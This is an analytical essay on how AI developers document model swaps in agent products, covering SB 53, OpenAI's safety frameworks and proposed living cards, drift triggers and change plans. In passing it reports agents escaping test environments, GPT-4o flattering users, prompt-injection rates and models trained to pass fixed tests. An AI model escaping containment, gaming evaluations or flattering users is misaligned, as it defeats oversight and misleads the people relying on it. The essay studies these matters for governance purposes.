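The developer knows the most about its systems. It has the weights and the internal test results, and it may know about a weakness that it can't safely describe in public. But if it finds that a change was substantial, it faces more tests, a delayed release or an awkward document. That gives it a reason to decide close cases in its own favour, even if everyone involved is honest.

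#### Small changes

Whether a developer must write a new document can also depend on which earlier version it compares the new one with. Suppose a product resists 90 percent of prompt injections, and a rule requires a new document when that rate falls by at least 5 points. Three updates each lower the rate by 2 points. If the developer compares each update with the one before, no update triggers the rule, although the product now resists only 84 percent. If it compares each update with the last version it documented, the third update triggers the rule.

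OpenAI's rules deal unevenly with small changes that add up. The thresholds in the Preparedness Framework are absolute, so many small improvements can eventually take a model over one of them, though OpenAI has to notice. OpenAI reasoned in roughly this way when it treated ChatGPT agent as "High" in biology. The six-month check also lets small changes accumulate, because OpenAI asks whether capabilities have changed since the last update to the report. The footnote on fine-tuned models is weaker, because OpenAI starts by presuming that each new variant needs no extra measures.

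Under SB 53, a developer determines whether a model is large enough to be covered by adding the computing power used for later fine-tuning and other material modifications to that used for the original training. A series of updates can therefore bring a model within the law. The law adds up small changes only for this purpose, not to decide whether they make the model "substantially modified".

### Discretion or fixed thresholds

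OpenAI says it keeps its triggers flexible because it can now improve models more often and with less training than before. It relies on automated tests for most releases and saves slow, expensive studies for cases that need them. It also expects most deployments to reuse existing safeguards. Requiring a full evaluation after every update could take expert testers away from the models that most need them.

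Discretion can also make a developer more cautious, as OpenAI was when it gave ChatGPT agent its precautionary "High" rating. A company bound to a fixed score might have waited to assign that rating until the model reached the score. Some risks may have no good score. In its governance framework, OpenAI describes its approach to harmful manipulation as exploratory and argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

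Abraham and Bucknall object that words such as "material" and "substantial" rarely come with a measurable threshold. An outsider who thinks OpenAI should have updated a document can't show that the company broke its rule, because the rule refers to OpenAI's own judgement. They prefer fixed triggers, though they concede that someone has to decide which behaviours matter and that developers might optimise for the chosen tests while other behaviour gets worse.

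The case for discretion is good when deciding how much to test, but much weaker when deciding whether to tell readers that a product's model has changed. OpenAI didn't need to run a biology study to add a dated line naming the new model to the deep research card. Neither the disclosure section of the Preparedness Framework nor SB 53's section on transparency reports requires a developer to mark an old card as superseded.

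SB 53 also gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague. A large developer that violates its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. A company that promised a new product card within a week of every model change could be penalized for missing the deadline, but a violation would be much harder to prove if the company had promised an update "as appropriate."

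### Complaints and enforcement

The closest thing to a public test of these duties is a complaint about new models. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported in September that the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, had accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year. OpenAI's governance framework set out risk tiers for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. The group objected that the company hadn't published tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra.

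OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It had assessed GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 under the Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach. This reply addresses only part of the complaint, because loss of control isn't one of the tracked categories in that older framework, and several of OpenAI's agents had recently escaped their test environments.

The legal case is uncertain, however. OpenAI promises in its governance framework to use tiers "where appropriate and practicable". It also has no finished tiers for a fourth category, harmful manipulation, so it couldn't have assigned one. But SB 53 requires large developers to summarise the assessments they make under their frameworks and the results. If OpenAI assessed loss of control for these models, it should have summarised the findings. Otherwise, it would have to explain why its framework allowed it to skip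 the assessment.

The Midas Project can publicise its complaint, but only California's Attorney General can sue for the penalty. In November 2026 the Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. He accused the company of creating a public nuisance and of unfair or fraudulent business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). He alleged that OpenAI had tested models it knew to be dangerous without proper oversight.

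Part of the suit concerns OpenAI's public promises about safety and security, which Bonta called deceptive, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He asked the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI responded that he was singling it out for a problem every major AI lab had identified, and that it had published detailed technical and independent reports on the incident.

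Neither report describes a claim about an outdated system card, and no enforcement action over one is publicly known. But SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a developer might violate it by continuing to present an old "Low" rating as current after switching the product to a far more dangerous model. The developer could defend itself by showing that it made the statement in good faith and that the statement was reasonable under the circumstances. A visible date on the card would probably help. The prohibition usually wouldn't cover an outdated figure for prompt injection or confirmations.

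## Proposals for versioned product documentation

Current rules let a developer put a new model into an agent product without recording the change in the product's safety documents. Researchers have proposed records that would show what a product consisted of on any date, and triggers that would determine when a change requires new tests. A product needs both, because a record alone can't show whether the new model is safe, and without a record readers can't tell which system a test result applies to.

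### Records of what runs

Sidhpurwala and colleagues at the software company Red Hat propose a living system card that gets a new version whenever the system changes. It would contain a blueprint of the system with the version of every model, a log of known hazards and the safeguards against each, and a list of the flaws that the current version fixes. Every hazard would have a number such as ASH-2025-0142, much as software flaws already have public CVE numbers. They would prefer a central body to assign the numbers, but until one exists they would let each company number its own hazards, which they admit could cause confusion.

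The card's example is an invented health chatbot. Users discover that they can get dangerous medical advice by asking about celebrities' wellness trends. The developer makes a filter more sensitive to such questions and adds a line to the system prompt. It then publishes version 1.3 of the card, listing the date, the hazard number and the parts of the system it changed. The model stays the same, so a reader who checked only the model's version would miss a change in the product's safety.

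The example also shows how uninformative a versioned record can be. The history jumps from version 1.0 to 1.2 without explanation. The developer reports that version 1.2 adjusted the model's parameters to make the chatbot faster and affected no safety components, but it cites no test. The entry for version 1.3 gives no figure for how well the fix works and links to an incident report that outsiders can't open. The proposal also makes a description of the agentic architecture (how the model, its tools and any helper agents fit together) optional, though readers of an agent's card need it most.

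Software would fill in much of the card while engineers build the product, taking the model's version from the company's registry and the filter settings from their configuration files. The company could also program its release system to block a launch if a known hazard has no status or a filter has gone back to an older version. This makes it harder to forget an entry, but the software records what engineers configured, not the effects of a change. An automatic record of Claude Code in spring 2026 would have included the faulty code change of 26 March, but not the fact that it made the model forget its reasoning. The record might still have shortened the search for the cause.

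Other proposed documents cover parts of the same ground:

| Document | Fields | What it would add for an agent product |
|---|---|---|
| Living system card | Components and data flows, model versions, intended use, hazards and safeguards, flaws fixed, dated history | A history of the whole product |
| AI bill of materials | Name, version, supplier and origin of each component, including models and datasets | An inventory of parts |
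| Model changelist | Groups of inputs on which the new model does better or worse than the old one, with the size of the difference | The effect of an update on behaviour |
| Reward report | What the developer optimises for, what feedback the system learns from, whom it affects, when the developer will review it, earlier changes | The reasons behind a change |
| Policy card | Version and validity dates, permitted and forbidden actions, when the agent must ask a person, what it must log, how the rules can change | The rules the agent is supposed to follow |

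An AI bill of materials is the easiest of these to produce, because it extends a list that many software companies already keep. For Operator, it would have listed the model, the browser and the injection monitor with their versions. It could also include content hashes for the files. But a bill of materials contains no test results, so it can't show whether the new model asks the user for confirmation before making a payment.

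*Model changelists* (Eyuboglu, Goel and colleagues, 2024) proposed listing what got better and what got worse in each update to a commercial machine-learning service. It found updates that improved a model's overall performance but made it worse on a particular group of inputs. ChatGPT agent showed the same pattern in 2025. It ignored irrelevant instructions more often than o3 Operator but refused fewer high-stakes financial tasks. A changelist would have included the drop in refusals among the things that got worse.

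*Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2023) proposes reward reports for systems that learn from feedback. A developer would write down what it is optimising for and update the report when that changes. A reward report on GPT-4o in April 2025 would have listed users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a new training signal. Reviewers could then have asked whether people also give a thumbs-up to flattery. They might not have thought to ask, but the report would have given OpenAI's uneasy testers a possible cause to investigate.

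A policy card contains rules instead of results. *Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) describes a card that software can read. Each rule allows an action, forbids it or requires the agent to refer it to a person. In the grocery example, a rule could require Operator to refer every payment to the user. Because the card has a fixed format, software can compare two versions and list the rules that changed. It can also reject faulty cards, such as one that expires before it takes effect.

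Mavračić's published format requires a policy card to name the application, the people involved and the jurisdiction, but not the model. A card could therefore stay the same after a model swap and still pass every automatic check. That is a problem when the model, rather than the control code, has to apply the rules.

### Triggers for new tests

The fixed triggers that Abraham and Bucknall prefer come in three kinds, each with its own obligation:

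| Trigger | What sets it off | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large enough shift on a set of benchmarks, a significant change in refusals on a fixed safety test, or a new dangerous capability | Evaluate the system again in full |
| Behavioural drift | Answers to a large set of prompts move further than a calibrated threshold, or the model follows required formats less reliably | Update the documentation |
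| Component | A change to the system prompt, classifiers, document retrieval, routing, tools, computing budget for answers or tokenizer (which splits text into tokens) | Log the change publicly within a fixed time |

The component trigger would have covered several changes that came without a safety document. OpenAI changed the computing budget for GPT-5.2 Thinking when it reduced the model's thinking time in January 2026, and Anthropic changed Claude Code's system prompt to make it write less. Neither company would have needed to run a full evaluation, but both would have had to publish a dated entry that users could compare with their own complaints.

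The list of components doesn't include the underlying model. A model swap would lead to new documents only if it changed capability or behaviour enough, which the developer has to run tests to find out. The simplest fix is to add the model to the list. Every swap would then produce at least a dated entry, and the developer could use a short set of tests to decide whether a full evaluation is necessary.

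Abraham and Bucknall describe their thresholds as illustrative and leave their calibration to others. This is a bigger job than it may seem, as Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, show for one kind of drift test. They convert an agent's written reasoning into vectors (lists of numbers that represent its meaning) and average them to form a baseline. They later do the same with recent reasoning and calculate:

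D = 1 − cos(g, p)

Here g is the baseline average, p is the recent average and cos is the cosine of the angle between them. D is zero if they point in the same direction. Even for an unchanged agent, D is rarely exactly zero, because both averages come from limited samples. The random part of D grows with 1/N + 1/M, where N and M are the two sample sizes.

A common shortcut is to split the baseline sample in half and measure how far apart the halves are. With 500 baseline samples, this gives 1/250 + 1/250 = 0.008. But if the monitor compares all 500 with only 100 recent samples, the correct figure is 1/500 + 1/100 = 0.012, which is 50 percent larger. In their simulation, the shortcut raised an alarm for about 90 percent of the unchanged agents in the highest risk tier, although the intended rate was 5 percent. Using the real sample sizes fixed the problem. A drift trigger with the same mistake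 would prompt so many unnecessary updates from a developer that people would soon ignore it.

#### Suspension until the agent passes again

Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj also propose the strictest rule for a model swap. They write for banks, whose agents may run on a model that an outside company can replace at any time. When the model changes, the bank would immediately suspend the agent, throw away its old baseline and repeat its validation tests. For agents in the highest of three risk tiers, these tests include prompt-injection attacks and at least 500 samples of reasoning. The agent could return only after passing, with no exceptions for the top two tiers.

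Each agent would have a configuration file listing its model's identifier and version, its tools, the agents it depends on and a hash of its system prompt. Every time the agent ran, the bank's software would compare the registered hash with that of the prompt in use. An edit to the prompt would therefore suspend the agent too.

The rule makes sense for an agent that can execute trades or decide on loans. A bank that uses an alias could still have its agents suspended because a supplier released a new model overnight. If the bank pins a snapshot instead, it can test the next one while the old one keeps working. A developer like OpenAI decides when to switch models, so it could get the same protection by testing the new model before the switch, without interrupting anyone's work.

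The bank also has to know that the model has changed. Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj propose software that regularly checks the supplier's API for a new version, but this works only if the supplier reports one. They tested their system in a simulation of 17 agents, with artificial data and no real language model. When one agent failed its test, the software blocked the six agents that depended on it and left the other ten running. The simulation didn't include a model swap.

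#### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It breaks the main claim into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each. A card lists test results, whereas a safety case also shows which conclusions depend on them. After a change, the developer can follow the argument and find the parts that no longer hold.

A safety case for Operator's "Low" autonomy rating would have included "the model misreads long strings" as a separate claim with its own evidence. When OpenAI changed the model to o3, anyone revising the case would have had to ask whether that claim was still true, a question the addendum never addressed.

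A safety case works only if the developer writes down the assumptions behind it. A safety case for the April 2025 update to GPT-4o would probably have missed sycophancy, because nobody had included it among the claims to check. Safety cases also take expert time to write and review, so they are better suited to severe risks than to every small change in a shopping agent.

### Change plans for medical devices

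The US Food and Drug Administration has dealt with a similar problem in medical software, which manufacturers may want to improve after the agency has authorised it. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan to have certain future changes authorised in advance. The plan describes the changes, explains how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If a later change fits the plan and passes its tests, the manufacturer can release it without a new application. Other significant changes go through the normal process.

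Suppose a program looks for signs of pneumonia in X-rays. Its plan might let the manufacturer retrain it on images from new scanners, provided that the program still finds at least as many cases as before. The plan wouldn't let the manufacturer turn it into a program for diagnosing tumours.

The most useful idea for agent products is that the manufacturer sets the conditions for changing the model before it sees the test results. OpenAI could have published a plan with Operator in January 2025, promising to replace the model only if the new one asked for confirmation at least as often and resisted a fresh set of prompt injections at least as well. Readers could then have checked the o3 results against that promise. The plan would also have made it harder for OpenAI to drop a test that appeared in January but not in May, such as the count of mistakes on typical tasks.

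Some features of these plans don't carry over to AI agents. The FDA reviews a device's plan, whereas no agency would review Operator's. A medical device also has a narrow purpose, and the planned changes are specific. Replacing an agent's model with the next one may change everything the agent does, so a plan that allowed it would have to rely almost entirely on its tests. Those tests would also need updating as attackers invent new methods, which is less of a concern for a program that reads X-rays.

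### What developers already do

In May 2025, the month it changed Operator's model, OpenAI opened a safety evaluations hub with results on hallucinations, harmful content and jailbreaks. According to Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content*, the hub was meant to provide ongoing updates to supplement system cards, which describe safety only at launch.

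OpenAI has since built a site for its system cards, *Deployment safety*. A November 2026 copy lists eight recent documents, including an October 2026 update on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna and an addendum to the Luna card dated 29 October. OpenAI therefore now publishes safety documents for at least some updates that keep a model's name, which it had not done for GPT-4o in April 2025.

The list also shows that all three models OpenAI added to ChatGPT Work that autumn, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra, have a document on this site. "General model card only" is therefore a fairer label for these additions than "none found", unless one of the documents tests its model inside Work. No title on the list mentions Work, Codex, dots or deep research. The document for Terra is an addendum to the card for GPT-6 Astra, so a Work user has to know to look there, much as Operator's users had to look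 under o3.

Anthropic includes changelogs in some of its system cards, and Google prints the date of the latest revision on its model cards. A changelog is more useful, because a reader who sees only a new date can't tell whether the company corrected a typo or replaced a safety result.

#### Old cards and links to new ones

The o3 and o4-mini card is still available and has the clearest warning of any card discussed here. OpenAI has put "This system is no longer in production" at the top, with a pointer to the current card. The *o3 and o4-mini system card* page on OpenAI's main website also links to the addenda for Codex and Operator. Readers can therefore get from the model to the product, but not from the product to the model.

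In June 2026, the ChatGPT agent card needed a different label, such as "this product now uses a different model", because the product still existed but reportedly ran on other models.

Updating old cards can also introduce errors. The o3 card gives its publication date as 1 March 2024, more than a year before OpenAI released o3. In April 2026 OpenAI added a section to the card on how well a monitor can follow the model's reasoning. In one sentence OpenAI wrote that it had assessed GPT-5.2 Thinking, though the rest of the section is about o3. It added a similar section to the GPT-5.2 card the same day and may have copied the sentence from there. A reader searching for GPT-5.2's results could easily mistake o3's for them.

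Smaller changes may get only a note. On 24 April 2026, a day after publishing the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI noted on the card's page that it had added information about safeguards in the API. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to web pages, stores old and new text side by side. Such trackers are useful when a company overwrites a page, but they can exaggerate the importance of trivial edits. ConductAtlas reported that the GPT-5.5 page had shifted its emphasis towards newer documents, but this may have been only a change in the links to further reading.

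Abraham and Bucknall suggest three measures of how far such records fall behind: the share of deployed versions with no changelog entry, the share of retired versions with no retirement notice, and the number of changes made compared with the number of behavioural updates documented. They haven't calculated any of these. Doing so would require monitoring the companies over a long period, and outsiders could count only the changes they detected, so a company that hides its updates well would probably score better than it should.

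### Which proposals anyone has tried

| Proposal | How far it has got |
|---|---|
| Living system card | Prototype software and an invented example. OpenAI's dated updates do part of the job for models. |
| AI bill of materials | Standard formats exist. No public one is known for the agents discussed here. |
| Model changelist | Researchers made them for real updates to commercial services. |
| Reward report | Researchers wrote samples, including one for Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3. |
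| Policy card | Sample cards for finance, healthcare and defence, with software that checks them. |
| Three triggers | On paper only. |
| Revised safety cases | Established in industries such as nuclear power. No public one is known for a model swap in an agent product. |
| Suspension until revalidation | A simulation without a model swap. |
| Predetermined change control plan | In use for medical devices. None is known for an agent product. |

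The records are more developed than the triggers, probably because a company can try a new kind of record without promising anything about its next release. There is still little evidence that the records work. The papers on living cards and policy cards show that software can produce or check these records, but neither tests whether customers who read them make better decisions.

### A version record for Operator

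A version record doesn't have to be elaborate. The one below uses only what OpenAI published about Operator and its successor:

| Field | January 2025 | May 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Operator research preview | Operator research preview | ChatGPT agent, Operator's successor |
| Product version | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Underlying model | Operator model built on GPT-4o | Version of o3 trained for Operator | New model in the o3 family |
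| Model snapshot | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Tools | Browser | Browser | Visual and text browsers, terminal, connected apps |
| Safeguards | Blocked sites, confirmations, Watch Mode, injection monitor | Same approach, with the monitor unchanged | Similar safeguards, plus limits on the terminal, memory off and biology filters |
| Tests run or re-run | Refusals, jailbreaks, injections, confirmations, mistakes, biology, autonomy | Refusals, jailbreaks, the same 31 injection scenarios, confirmations; biology check without scores | Refusals, jailbreaks, new injection tests, confirmations, biology |
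| Tests carried over | GPT-4o's ratings for persuasion and cybersecurity | o3's ratings for severe risks; January's monitor results, by implication | Not disclosed |
| Document | Operator System Card, 23 January | Addendum to the o3 and o4-mini card, 23 May | ChatGPT Agent System Card, 17 July |
| What happened next | Website moved to o3 in May; API version ran until July 2026 | Website reportedly closed on 31 August | Later models reported, but not disclosed by OpenAI |

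The table took three documents to assemble, but OpenAI could have written each column in a few minutes on the day of the change. A user who saw the May column would have known straight away which document to open and that the monitor's results came from its work with the old model.

The snapshot row is the least satisfactory because the only dated identifier OpenAI published for an Operator model belongs to the API version. A fuller record would have a separate column for the API release. OpenAI has not disclosed whether the website ran exactly the same model in March.

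Such a record also needs to include the conditions under which OpenAI obtained each test result. In the o3 card, OpenAI reported that o3 correctly answered 49 percent of the questions in SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. In the ChatGPT agent card, OpenAI reported a score of 95 percent for o3 on the same test and explained that the model could browse the web this time but not in the earlier test. Without that explanation, a reader might have concluded that OpenAI had secretly replaced o3.

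A permanent name and version number for each test would also help. In the July card's test of confirmations before critical actions, ChatGPT agent asked before every financial transaction. OpenAI left the Operator column for that test blank, although it had reported in May that o3 Operator also asked before every financial transaction in its test. With fixed names and versions, readers would know whether they could compare the two results.

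### Objections to keeping such records

Most of a version record requires no testing. Software can enter the model, the tools and the date, and the entry can include a list of tests still to be run. Developers may object that a full evaluation every time ChatGPT Work gets a new model would take testers away from other work, but the short tests that show whether a full evaluation is necessary could run automatically before the release.

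Requiring every test before every change would be a mistake. When OpenAI improved Operator's injection monitor in a single day, users were better off because the company didn't wait. Abraham and Bucknall would let a developer make this kind of change first and log it within a fixed time. They still expect companies to resist their proposal because it would expose them to more audits and leave them less freedom. They point out that aviation, pharmaceuticals and medical devices already have rules for disclosing changes. These precedents show that such rules are workable, but they may still be burdensome for a company that releases a new model every month.

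Publishing some information could help attackers. OpenAI left details of attacks and of its updates against them out of the ChatGPT agent card to avoid providing "a roadmap for future attackers". Sidhpurwala and colleagues propose publishing a system's design and its general hazards, but sharing the exact prompts, filter thresholds and ways around the safeguards only with trusted people. They argue that open-source software became more secure because outsiders could inspect it and report flaws.

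The comparison with software is limited because a programmer can often fix a reported flaw completely, while a model may remain vulnerable to prompt injection however many examples its developer trains it on. A developer has good reason to delay listing a hazard until it has reduced the risk, but little reason to withhold the model's name and the date it changed, since neither shows an attacker how to get past the monitor. OpenAI already publishes more sensitive information, such as the share of attacks that succeed.

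Fixed tests create a different problem, because developers can train their models to pass them. Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the tests regularly or giving qualified outsiders secret ones, though they concede that neither would fully solve the problem. Changing the tests also makes results harder to compare, as the Operator documents show. A sensible compromise is to keep a small set of tests permanently and replace the others, running each new test on the old model while it is still available. OpenAI did this with its harder hacking challenges in July 2025.

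Outsiders must be able to run secret tests without losing their accounts. Abraham and Bucknall propose protecting people who test in good faith for research, audits or public oversight. To qualify, testers might have to explain their methods, have no commercial aim and notify the developer within a set time. The commercial condition could exclude testing companies with paying clients, which are among the outsiders most able to afford repeated tests of an agent.

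Few people will read a long record. Anthropic's card for Opus 4.7 has more than two hundred pages, and a history made of such cards would be useless to most customers. Sidhpurwala and colleagues propose one version for people and another for software. A business could have its software read every update and alert someone only when a result fell below the company's own limit. Someone who uses ChatGPT Work to fill out a passport form won't do that, so they need a line in the app with the model's name, the date it last changed and a link to what OpenAI tested.
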